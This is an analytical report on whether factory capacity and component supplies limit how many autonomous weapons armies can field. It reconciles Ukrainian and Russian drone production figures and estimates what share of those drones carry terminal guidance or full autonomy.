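# Manufacturing and Materials Limits as Predictors of How Many Autonomous Weapons Can Be Fielded

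## What is being counted, and what a production bottleneck is

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Its targeting software costs almost nothing to copy, so an army with a program that can find and attack vehicles can load it onto a thousand drones nearly as easily as onto one. But each drone also needs motors, a battery, a camera and usually an explosive charge, which somebody has to make and assemble. Do factories and raw materials therefore limit how many autonomous weapons an army can field, and if so, can a forecaster predict the number by looking at the factories?

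The war in Ukraine has made these practical questions. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the London defence institute RUSI that draws on interviews with 18 specialists, describes drone use on both sides growing from tens of thousands a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands a month in 2024. Most were small aircraft with several rotors. Many were FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the camera feed and usually uses once, as a munition. An FPV drone can cost as little as several hundred dollars. An army that relies on them has to keep replacing them, which is a reason to expect production to matter a great deal. One reason to doubt this is that many of the parts come from much larger civilian industries. The battery cells, for example, are the same kind that electric cars use.

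### Where autonomy begins

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). The two most common definitions are an American one and one from the Red Cross.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons whose operator can stop an attack, as long as the weapon could continue without the operator.

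The 2021 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also starts from a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Under this definition, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a vehicle. That person therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack.

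The two definitions agree on most drones but differ on borderline cases, which can change a count a lot. The Red Cross has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. The US directive excludes mines. A total that included them would have little to do with drones or software.

Small drones fall along a scale, according to how much of the attack a person still controls.

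| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who steers at the end | Place in the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Outside its scope, as a manually guided munition |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Semi-autonomous |
| Autonomous weapon with a supervisor | Software | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous; a person can stop the attack |
| Autonomous weapon without a supervisor | Software | Software | Autonomous |

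Terminal guidance, in the second row, is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has already chosen. It lets the drone finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. News reports often call such drones "AI drones" or "autonomous drones", but under the directive they are semi-autonomous because the operator still chooses the target.

The distinction between the second row and the third is subtle. The directive lets an operator select a group of targets as well as a single one, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. So a drone that a soldier sends at a tank column the soldier has picked out is semi-autonomous. The same drone, with the same camera and processor, becomes an autonomous weapon when the soldier sends it to search a valley for any tank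 of a certain model. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on the weapon's sophistication.

Customs records and production figures can show how many drones, cameras or processors a country has, but not how soldiers use the drones. Production data therefore bear directly on the total number of drones. To estimate the number of autonomous weapons, a forecaster also needs the autonomy share, which is the fraction of drones produced or used that have working autonomous functions. Even that fraction can mix terminal guidance with full target selection, unless whoever did the counting separated them.

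The American definitions may also change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In July *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, still treated the update as pending. It argues that people routinely use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, and it proposes tightening the existing wording. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes much further. It argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, separate from the drone that delivers the explosive. Under that definition, a single autonomous weapon could direct thousands of ordinary drones,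 and it would have no production rate. The proposal has some logic, but the software would still need munitions to strike with, so the number of strikes would still depend on how many munitions an army has.

### The parts of a small electric drone

For the purposes of supply, a small electric drone comes down to six kinds of part.

- Motors turn the propellers, which lift and steer the aircraft. The commonest layout has four. Each motor contains rare-earth magnets, which are strong permanent magnets, usually of neodymium, iron and boron.
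- The battery powers everything on board and largely decides how far the drone can fly and how much it can carry.
- The electronics include the flight controller (a small computer that keeps the aircraft stable), the circuits that feed the motors, and the radio. Autonomous functions also need a processor able to run the software.
- The camera gives the pilot a view and gives any guidance software its input. Thermal cameras, which work at night, may need the metal germanium.
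- The airframe holds the other parts together.
- The payload is whatever the drone is there to deliver. In an attack drone this is an explosive charge.

Few parts on this list are used in only one kind of weapon. Tollast notes that the interceptor drones Ukraine buys often use the same motors as its small multirotor aircraft. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the flight controller in the Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone, has the same processor as those in many FPV drones. Foxeer cameras, which FPV builders use, have been found on the much larger Geran-2. A million motors could go into 250,000 attack drones, or into fewer attack drones plus some scouts, interceptors and supply carriers. The army and its buyers decide the mix, so anyone forecasting from parts has to assume one.

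### From capacity to use

Officials, companies and journalists give figures for drones at different stages, often without saying which stage. A hypothetical country illustrates how much these figures can differ.

Suppose a country's factories could make 100,000 small attack drones a month if money, parts and workers were all available. This is their capacity. In June they actually make 60,000, which is their output. Army units receive 50,000 of these before the month ends, which count as deliveries, while the other 10,000 sit in warehouses or wait for inspection. The units already held 20,000 working drones on 1 June. Of the new arrivals, 5,000 turn out to be faulty or break in handling, and over the month the units launch 45,000, which counts as use. The 20,000 working drones they have left on 30 June are the fielded stock, meaning the weapons that units hold and can use at a given moment.

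If one drone in ten has working autonomous functions, that stock includes 2,000 such drones. Some of those may have only terminal guidance, so the number of autonomous weapons in the strict sense may be smaller. A minister could truthfully report a capacity of 100,000 drones a month in a week when the front held fewer than 2,000 autonomous weapons.

Real figures have to be sorted in the same way. Tollast cites 4.5 million FPV drones for Ukraine in 2025, which is the number the country hoped to buy, and he treats it only as an indicator. He also gives a combined "production volume" of about 48,000 drones a year for three leading US makers as of July 2025, which could mean either actual output or capacity. The British Army took delivery of 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, while the US military's figure of 10,000 for that year is the number ordered, including some for training.

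Armies also lose drones after delivery, so they can deploy fewer than they receive. A British Army officer told Tollast that FPV drones can have high rates of accident and equipment failure because they take a lot of training to fly. Tollast estimates that the British and American purchases would have lasted only several days at the rates of loss in Ukraine.

Fielded stock also depends on how hard an army is fighting. If the units in the invented country launch 60,000 drones in June instead of 45,000, they end the month with 5,000, even though factory output has not changed. In peacetime, a country that makes only 5,000 a month and uses almost none could hold more than 200,000 after four years, though many might be out of date because radio jamming and other defences keep changing. The size of a country's stock is therefore weak evidence of how much its factories can produce.

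In the United States, fielding also depends on a review unrelated to manufacturing. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance, are exempt, as are certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. A company could therefore have a working production line for fully autonomous attack drones but none in service. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hurried revision might speed up fielding and leave less time for testing. If the new rules did shorten the review, the number of autonomous weapons in American units could rise without any change in the factories.

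### The scarcest input

The invented country made 60,000 drones in June, though it had room to make 100,000. The simplest explanation treats a drone as a recipe with fixed proportions: four motors, one battery, one set of electronics, one camera, one airframe and one payload. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. A spare battery cannot replace a missing motor, so the input that is scarcest relative to the recipe limits output.

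| Input | Needed per drone | Supply in June | Drones this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 4 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Sets of electronics | 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Batteries | 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Cameras | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Assembly work | 1 place on the line | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Airframes and payloads | 1 of each | 120,000 of each | 120,000 |

Output equals the smallest number in the last column. Motors are the binding constraint, meaning the one input that limits output now. Another 40,000 motors would add 10,000 drones. More of any other input would add nothing, so another 10,000 batteries, for example, would go into storage.

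Extra motors also stop helping beyond that point. If the country doubled its supply to 480,000 motors, it would have enough for 120,000 drones, but output would rise by only a sixth, to 70,000, because electronics would then be the scarcest input. A forecast based on a single input, however important, is good only until another constraint takes over, which may happen after a small rise in output. The binding constraint can also be something other than a part, such as money. If the defence ministry could pay for only 40,000 drones in June, motors would pile up unused.

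Software can be copied, so it isn't a scarce input, but autonomous attack may require a scarce part, a more powerful processor. If the country can get only 6,000 of these processors in June, at most 6,000 of its 60,000 drones can be autonomous. But if engineers get the program to run on the electronics that every drone already carries, the processor limit disappears. One software update could then raise the autonomous share from a tenth to nearly all, and production statistics would not show the change. Limits on parts should therefore predict the total number of drones better than the number of autonomous ones.

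Dependence means relying on a supplier for an input, whether or not that input limits output now. People often confuse it with a binding constraint. Suppose the invented country buys all its cameras from one foreign company and makes all its motors at home. It depends completely on that company for cameras, but motors limit its output. Cameras would become the binding constraint if the company cut its shipments by more than a third, from 90,000 to below 60,000.

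Tollast's findings show the same gap in practice. China supplies roughly 80 percent of the world market for small multirotor drones, including components, and dominates production of the magnets in their motors. Even so, he judges that Chinese restrictions on components may not threaten Ukraine's mass use of drones in the near term. He is less optimistic about NATO countries, which would struggle to replace Chinese parts once shortages arose. Dependence can also turn into a shortage abruptly, as it did in December 2024, when China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio.

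### Substitution and time

The fixed recipe describes one month in one factory fairly well. It becomes less accurate over longer periods because makers can replace a scarce input with another part, supplier, material or design, at some cost and after some delay. Tollast finds that Ukrainian drones are often modular, so builders can change components without redesigning the whole aircraft. He credits this flexibility with helping them adapt quickly despite jamming and occasional parts shortages. Finding another source of magnets is much harder than swapping one camera for another, because the new supplier needs its own raw materials and processing plants, and drone makers have to compete for the magnets with very large civilian demand.

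Lead time is the delay between deciding to add supply and receiving it. Suppose that in June the invented country orders 80,000 extra motors a month from a second supplier, with a lead time of six months. Output stays at 60,000 drones a month until December, as in the table above. From December there are enough motors for 80,000 drones a month but only enough electronics for 70,000, so output rises to 70,000. Forecasts for September and the following spring would therefore need different constraints, even though the factories and the recipe were the same.

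The cost can matter as much as the delay. Tollast reports that some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones, and an executive at an American drone company told him that prices as low as Ukraine's would be hard to reach without Chinese parts unless production grew enormously. Suppose that each drone in the invented country costs $400, including four motors at $10 each, and that the ministry spends $24 million a month, enough for 60,000 drones. If the only motors available cost ten times as much, a drone would cost $760 and the same budget would buy about 31,600. The country would have enough motors, but its budget would limit it to little more than half as many drones as before.

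## Production records from Ukraine and Russia

President Volodymyr Zelensky told a NATO industry forum in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*, 2025). Ukraine made more than four million drones that year, about half of what Zelensky said was possible.

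Ukraine and Russia have expanded drone production further and faster than any other country at war, so their production figures are the best evidence of how quickly an army's supply can grow and what limits it. The table groups these figures by what they count.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine, all types | FPV drones delivered to the army | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few hundred to 1,200 | No figure | No figure |
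| 2023 | 800,000 | No figure | 300,000 |
| 2024 | 1.7 to 2.2 million | About 1.2 million | 4 million |
| 2025 | More than 4 million | About 3 million | 8 million |
| 2026 | 5 to 7 million expected | No total | Over 8 million for FPV drones alone; 10 million for all types |

### Reconciling the Ukrainian figures

Growth multiples for Ukrainian drone production mean little because they start from a very small 2022 figure, which sources also disagree on. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch counted 1,200 drones that year and concluded that output in 2024 was more than 1,400 times higher, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2025). Meduza's *Why Ukraine's defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of only a few hundred for 2022, which would make the multiple several times larger. Cat Buchatskiy of the Ukrainian analysis group Snake Island, interviewed in ChinaTalk's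 *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), puts the number at about 3,000 in February 2022 but adds that 99 percent of those came from China as complete aircraft.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine produced 800,000 drones in 2023. But UNN's *Ukraine has increased drone industry production capacity 10 times this year* (2024) cites a figure from Ukraine's digital ministry that puts the industry's 2023 capacity at 300,000. Output cannot exceed capacity, so the two figures must cover different things. The ministry may have left out drones built by volunteers. *Game of drones*, a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, describes a surge of private assembly in home workshops, paid for by public fundraising, when the state was not buying enough.

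The figures for 2024 look contradictory but mostly count different things.

- About 1.2 million is the number of FPV drones that reached the army. It follows from a statement by Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, in Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Shmyhal expected the army to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost 2.5 times as many as the year before.
- 1.6 million is the number of drones of all types for which the government signed contracts, according to OSW.
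- 1.7 million is StateWatch's count of drones made. It leaves out orders from charities, military units and city councils.
- 2.2 million is the estimate of everything Ukraine made, which both OSW and Euromaidan Press use. The Journal's "about 2 million" seems to be the same estimate, rounded.

If the last two counts otherwise agree, charities, military units and councils ordered about half a million drones in 2024, but nobody has published a separate total to confirm this. According to OSW, Ukraine also imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China that year. Many went to the front, but they should not be counted as production.

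The 2025 figures of 3 million and "more than 4 million" differ mainly because they include different kinds of drone. The first covers FPV drones delivered to the army, and the second adds reconnaissance drones, bombers, long-range drones and interceptors. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) gives a figure of 100,000 for interceptors. Tollast's 4.5 million for 2025 was a purchasing goal for FPV drones alone, whereas OSW gives 4.5 million as the expected output of all types, including just over 2 million FPV drones.

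Ukraine's defence ministry said in April that it wanted more than 7 million drones in 2026, as Wall reported in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026). In November, the Journal reported that Ukraine still expected about 7 million. Independent analysts expect 5 or 6 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine wants to be the biggest drone and robot producer worldwide* (2026).

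The official figure of 10 million drones was originally a statement about capacity. Shmyhal said that Ukraine would be able to build "up to 10 million" drones in 2026 if its partners paid for them, as quoted in Glavnoe's *Ukraine will be able to produce up to 10 million drones*. By 15 July 2026, Zelensky was presenting the figure as output, without the condition. "We are producing 10 million drones a year," he said, according to his office's account of the speech, the President of Ukraine's *The President* (2026). TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) then used the number for both capacity and output.

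Zelensky's figure of 10 million probably still means capacity, not the current pace of production, which would be about 830,000 drones a month. At that pace Ukraine would make 5 million in the second half of the year alone. A total of 7 million for the year would then leave only 2 million for the first half, a pace no faster than in 2025, although deliveries had risen sharply by then. Estimates of capacity vary widely. In January 2026 the security council put it at more than 8 million a year for FPV drones alone, spread over 160 companies, while Buchatskiy cites a figure of up to 5 million for the same product.

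### Deliveries reported as production

The state news agency Ukrinform's report *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА, ніж у 2025* (2026) gives figures that Ukraine's defence ministry published on 11 October 2026. They come from the ministry's Defence Procurement Agency, which buys weapons for the army. In recent months the agency had contracted for about 5.5 times as many drones of all types as in the same period of 2025. Its FPV contracts in 2026 already exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 54 percent, and FPV deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold.

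The Kyiv Independent reported the last of these under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The article correctly described orders and deliveries, but the headline suggested that one agency's deliveries of one kind of drone were the whole country's output. The percentage was also wrong, since a 3.7-fold rise is an increase of 270 percent.

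The ministry was probably comparing the same months of each year when it reported a 3.7-fold rise in deliveries. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, and a 3.7-fold rise over that full-year total would mean 8.9 million by early October, more than all the drones of every type that Ukraine expected to make in 2026. The agency's contracts give a better idea of the scale. If its 2025 contracts roughly matched its deliveries, a 54 percent rise would bring them to about 3.7 million, and it is unlikely to have received many more FPV drones than it ordered. That would still be large growth, and it fits a national total of 5 to 7 million.

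Some of the growth in the agency's deliveries may also reflect purchases that other state bodies or individual units used to make. The agency became the army's main supplier of FPV drones only in 2025, and taking over those purchases would raise its deliveries even if factories made no more drones.

The records for fibre-optic drones are easier to interpret because the 2025 and 2026 figures count deliveries through the same channel. These drones trail a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's signals, so radio jamming cannot cut the link. The agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025, and in 2026 it had delivered more than 92 percent of that number by 21 April, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). OSW dates the first deliveries to April 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled, from about 40,000 to more than 90,000.

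### Money and idle factories

The most widely repeated evidence that money limited Ukrainian output is that manufacturers used only 37 percent of their capacity in 2024. *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, a study by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, applies the figure to Ukrainian manufacturers in general, but the figure comes from Technological Forces of Ukraine, an association of private arms makers. According to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, the association found that private companies could have made more than 2.7 million weapons in 2024 but received orders for only 1 million from the state and charities. One million is 37 percent of 2.7 million.

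The 37 percent figure compares orders with capacity, and nobody measured what the factories made. Companies reported their own capacity in a survey by an association that wants the state to buy more. The association used the same survey to build a public counter of "weapons left unmade." According to Odessa Journal, the counter included over 1.6 million FPV drones, 72,000 larger strike drones and much smaller numbers of reconnaissance drones, long-range drones, ground robots and jammers. FPV drones make up about 95 percent of the total, so the figure mainly reflects FPV makers.

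National figures suggest that factories ran somewhat closer to capacity. The 2024 capacity figure of 4 million comes from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics (2024) with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. The study also lists a lack of financing among the industry's problems. Output of 2.2 million would be 55 percent of that capacity. dev.ua's *This year, Ukrainian gunsmiths from TFU expect revenue of 4 billion euros* (2025) reports that the association's 2025 survey also found average capacity use of 55 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because an average across companies can give a small workshop as much weight as a large plant.

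All these percentages probably overstate the unused capacity. If two companies are counting on the same shipment of motors, or on hiring the same engineers, adding their capacities together gives more drones than they could make in the same month. The overstatement grows with the number of companies.

Still, funding clearly affected output. In Hromadske's *We can do more*, Kateryna Mykhalko, the association's executive director, cited government statements that the whole arms industry could make $20 billion worth of goods but the state could buy only $6 billion. Output rose when funding increased. According to OSW, the government signed drone contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias in 2024, budgeted 775 billion (about $18.5 billion) for 2025, and added another 216 billion in July.

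The budget for 2025 was therefore nearly nine times the previous year's contracts, yet output only about doubled. The two sums are not directly comparable, because some of the budget may have gone unspent. The kind of drone also matters, since a government can spend far more while buying only a few more drones if the extra money goes to long-range models. At an assumed price of $500 each, eight million FPV drones would cost $4 billion. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine values the industry's total capacity at $55 billion a year, and its *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes about $25 billion of that to long-range strike weapons.

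By 2026 it had become harder to separate Ukraine's shortage of money from how it spent the money. In the first half of the year the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice the amount a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Under the Danish model, foreign partners were also paying Ukrainian factories directly, which brought in $6 billion in 2025 by Grey Dynamics' count. Yet Powers reports that in October €15.4 billion of the European Union's defence support for the year was still unused.

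Available money may not turn into drones for several reasons. In the association's 2025 survey, 79 percent of manufacturers said short state contracts held back their growth, since a company with orders for only a few months has little reason to build a new line. According to OSW, certification rules introduced in December 2024 to control quality made purchases take longer and created openings for corruption. In 2026 the price of optical fibre, most of which comes from China, swung by a factor of two to six, which made it hard to sign fixed-price contracts for fibre-optic drones.

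### Workers, strikes and the reported ceiling

In November 2026, industry insiders and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine's arms industry may be close to the limit of its growth. They said the constraints were money, skilled workers, Russian strikes and the number of companies sharing the available funds.

Many skilled workers have gone abroad or are fighting. In early 2024, the manager of a factory owned by the weapons company Ukrainian Armor was already struggling to keep qualified staff because the army had mobilised so many of them, according to PBS's *Ukraine ramps up spending on homemade weapons to help fight Russia*.

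It is unclear how many workers a drone industry of this size needs. Buchatskiy describes large plants where hundreds of employees assemble thousands of drones a month, including one that makes 10,000. If a plant of that size employs 500 people, making 7 million drones a year would take about 29,000 assembly workers, plus those who make the parts. This is a guess, but Ukraine can probably find that many people to assemble small drones, which suggests that the shortage is mostly of engineers and experienced technicians.

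Besides destroying factories, Russian strikes make it hard for companies to find space to expand, because owners are reluctant to rent out buildings that could become targets, Meduza reports. Buchatskiy says that many plants are completely underground. Some firms have moved production or headquarters abroad. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened a plant in Estonia, ReconCraft will build naval drones in Oregon, and other companies are setting up drone production in Britain and Germany. Production abroad also makes output harder to count, because a drone built in Germany by a Ukrainian company could appear in either country's total, or in both.

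Another complaint is that there are too many companies. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the same report, says that funding is split among more than 1,300 companies, which holds back the most promising ones. Small companies used to help Ukraine test new designs quickly. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who has advised the Ukrainian government on defence production, partly blames the large number of companies on the purchasing system, in which individual commanders can order their own equipment or receive it as donations.

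The figures for FPV drones give this some support. Three million drones a year is 250,000 a month, which 25 plants making 10,000 each could supply. Ukraine spreads the work over more than 160 companies, so the average company makes fewer than 1,600 a month. Larger plants would probably be cheaper per drone, but one reason for having so many small ones is that Russia cannot destroy them all at once, which OSW considers an advantage.

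Companies also take time to grow. According to Buchatskiy, Ukraine's biggest FPV makers needed two to three years to reach their present scale, mostly without outside investors. On the same schedule, a company that started expanding in late 2026 would reach full scale in 2028 or 2029, regardless of the state's 2027 budget.

The yearly totals do not yet show a ceiling. Output grew about 2.75-fold in 2024 and slightly less than twofold in 2025. In 2026 it will grow by around 70 percent if Ukraine reaches 7 million, but by only 25 to 50 percent if the independent analysts are right. Growth has slowed every year, which is normal as an industry gets bigger. The people who warned of a ceiling were describing the whole arms industry, which includes products much harder to make than FPV drones. For example, the head of the company that makes the Neptune cruise missile says its output will stay below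 1,000 this year (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ*). FPV production could keep growing even if missile production stalls.

### Russian output

The main figures for Russian FPV production come from Ukraine's military. In April 2026 its General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). This implies output of a little over 4 million in 2025. In May the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, put the planned totals at 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*, 2026).

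These figures for Russia's plans come from enemy officials who were asking allies for help and had a reason to stress the threat. The number of warheads makes their account slightly more credible, because it would cover every planned FPV drone and leave half a million for other types, as one would expect of a real production plan. The number of these drones Russia has made is unknown.

If both countries reach their goals, Russia will make more small attack drones than Ukraine in 2026, because Ukraine's goal of 7 million includes drones of every type. Rob Lee, a military researcher cited by Euromaidan Press, estimates that fibre-optic drones make up 30 to 50 percent of the FPV drones in some Russian units, compared with about 15 percent for Ukraine.

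Russia's long-range drones come largely from one plant, at Alabuga in the Tatarstan region. Grey Dynamics reports that the plant makes more than 5,500 Gerans a month, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone. It completed an order for 6,000 drones one year ahead of schedule. The cost of each drone fell from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025. The plant still depends on Chinese parts, although its chief executive claims it makes everything itself.

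At that rate Alabuga makes 66,000 long-range drones a year, fewer than one for every hundred FPV drones in Russia's plan, so they would barely affect a count of all Russian drones. But they cost more in total. At $70,000 each, they come to $4.6 billion, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 7.3 million planned FPV drones at $500 each.

Ukrainian long-range output is harder to establish. Grey Dynamics says that the company Fire Point makes over 200 long-range drones a day, or about 6,000 a month, which would put it slightly ahead of Alabuga. The security council says that Ukraine used six times as many long-range drones in 2025 as the year before, but it gives capacity only in dollars, at $25 billion. If all of that went on drones, it would buy 500,000 a year at $50,000 each, or 125,000 at $200,000 each.

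### How far to trust the figures

Outsiders can check very little of this directly. According to OSW, only 15.4 billion of the 114 billion hryvnias in Ukrainian drone contracts for 2024, about 14 percent, went through public tenders, and the rest is secret. Ukrainian officials have reasons to exaggerate, both to discourage Russia and to show donors that factories are ready for their money. OSW's financial totals for 2024 also differ widely, with 42.9 billion hryvnias of aircraft sales and up to 100 billion in company revenue. Taxes, other income and contracts that run into the following year may explain the gap, but a forecaster who estimated drone numbers from any one of these totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

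Independent figures make the general scale of reported production believable. The ministry's 374,000 fibre-optic drones are just under 16 percent of the 2.4 million FPV drones that the procurement agency delivered in 2025, very close to a different source's estimate of about 15 percent for Ukraine. Ukraine also rewards drone units for strikes confirmed on video, and Grey Dynamics reports 819,737 of these for 2025. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target. If the army launched most of its 3 million FPV drones and 20 to 40 percent succeeded, there would have been between 600,000 and 1.2 million successful strikes. The ranges are wide and the two measures of success differ, but an output of only a few hundred thousand drones would be inconsistent with that many videos.

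OSW estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500, but 3 million drones a year would be enough to give 100 brigades 2,500 each month. Either the brigade estimate is out of date, or many drones go to other units, break, or sit unused. Buchatskiy says that units commonly take new drones apart and rebuild them with different radios before flying them, so some drones counted as delivered are not yet ready to use.

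Wartime records show that Ukraine made roughly 2 million drones in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, give or take perhaps a quarter. Those totals were 55 and 50 percent of the capacity officials had stated for each year. At the same ratio, the official capacity of 10 million for 2026 would mean output of 5 to 5.5 million, near the lower end of current estimates. If Ukraine reaches 7 million, it will have used a larger share of its stated capacity than in either previous year. Two years of data are a weak basis for a general rule, and there is no stated capacity for Russia to apply it to.

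## How many drones carry autonomous functions

Ukraine made roughly 2 million drones in 2024, and pilots controlled nearly all of them remotely for the whole flight. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, found that the army began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance that year, about half a percent of the total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, counted only drones that definitely used AI and cautioned that the true number might be much higher, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

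A forecast of drone output is therefore mostly a forecast of remotely piloted drones. There is much less public evidence on the share of drones that have autonomous functions than on total output.

### Counts from orders and launches

The clearest figures after 2024 come from one supplier, the software company Auterion. Its Skynode S is a small computer with software that provides terminal guidance. In 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to pay $50 million for 33,000 of these modules for Ukraine, due by the end of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*. The order was ten times Auterion's previous shipments.

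Janes (2026) reported that in July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones that already contain the module, paid for by the German government. The same month, Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reported that Germany had financed 50,000 drones from the company that made the $400 drone in the headline. The two reports probably describe the same order, so adding their figures would count it twice.

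The best figures for Russia are launch counts. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, comes with basic homing software. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, along with about 400 Lancets, more expensive attack drones that can have a similar function.

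| Country and period | Drones or modules counted | Stage | Total for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | 10,000 drones | Ordered | About 2 million drones made | 0.5% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 33,000 modules | Due by the end of the year | More than 4 million drones made | 0.8% |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 50,000 drones | Deliveries from July | 5 to 7 million drones expected | 0.7 to 1% |
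| Russia, September 2025 | 2,600 drones | Launched | About 350,000 FPV drones made a month | 0.7% |

The Russian total is the least reliable number in the table because it is based on the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of Russian output. The 2025 and 2026 rows for Ukraine overlap, because modules that arrived late in 2025 probably went into drones built the following year. The two Auterion orders total 83,000, a little under 1 percent of the 9 to 11 million drones Ukraine will have made in those two years.

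These shares are minimums because they cover only publicly disclosed orders and launches. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module is not in the table, told CSIS that it was already mass-producing the module and supplying dozens of drone makers. If it and five other companies had each delivered as many modules as Auterion in 2025, Ukraine would have received 231,000 modules, including Auterion's, enough for less than 6 percent of the drones it made. In November 2025 Tollast found that only "a small percentage" of tactical drones in the war could lock on to a target, which is consistent with anything from 1 to 6 percent.

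The minimum share has also grown only modestly so far, from about half a percent to somewhat under 1 percent in two years. The number of counted drones rose from 10,000 to 50,000, but total output roughly tripled. The real share may have grown faster if the smaller suppliers did.

### What the counts include

Nearly all of these drones have terminal guidance only. On the Molniya, the operator picks a target and the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising whether it is a tank or a tractor. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (KSE Institute, 2026) reported that in Ukraine too, AI was still "mainly human-in-the-loop" in March 2026, meaning that a person takes part in each attack. Two months later, *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reported that Ukrainian drones were using machine vision in the last several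 hundred metres before impact.

The main candidate for an autonomous weapon in the strict sense is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In its Ukrainian study, published in early 2025, CSIS concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. A year later Bondar judged that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. Ukrainian specialists had found a mobile-network modem in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. Those from October and November had no way to communicate with an operator, but they had a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The wreckage shows that the weapon exists, but not how many Russia has made. V2Us probably make up far less than 1 percent of all Russian drones.

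Other ways of counting would give larger totals. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned system. By early 2025 the American company Skydio had shipped about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine that can recognise targets, and the German company Quantum Systems had more than 500 drones there whose recognition software was still in development. A count of "AI drones" could include all of these, although none of them carries out attacks. It could also include guidance kits fitted to the munition instead of the drone. The makers of FireFly, a guidance module for small bombs dropped by large drones, say they can make up to 10,000 a month, according to InternetUA's *Українські дрони отримали можливість скидати керовані боєприпаси* (2026). That would be 120,000 a year, more than all the Auterion orders, but the figure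 is a claimed capacity and counts bombs, and one drone may drop several.

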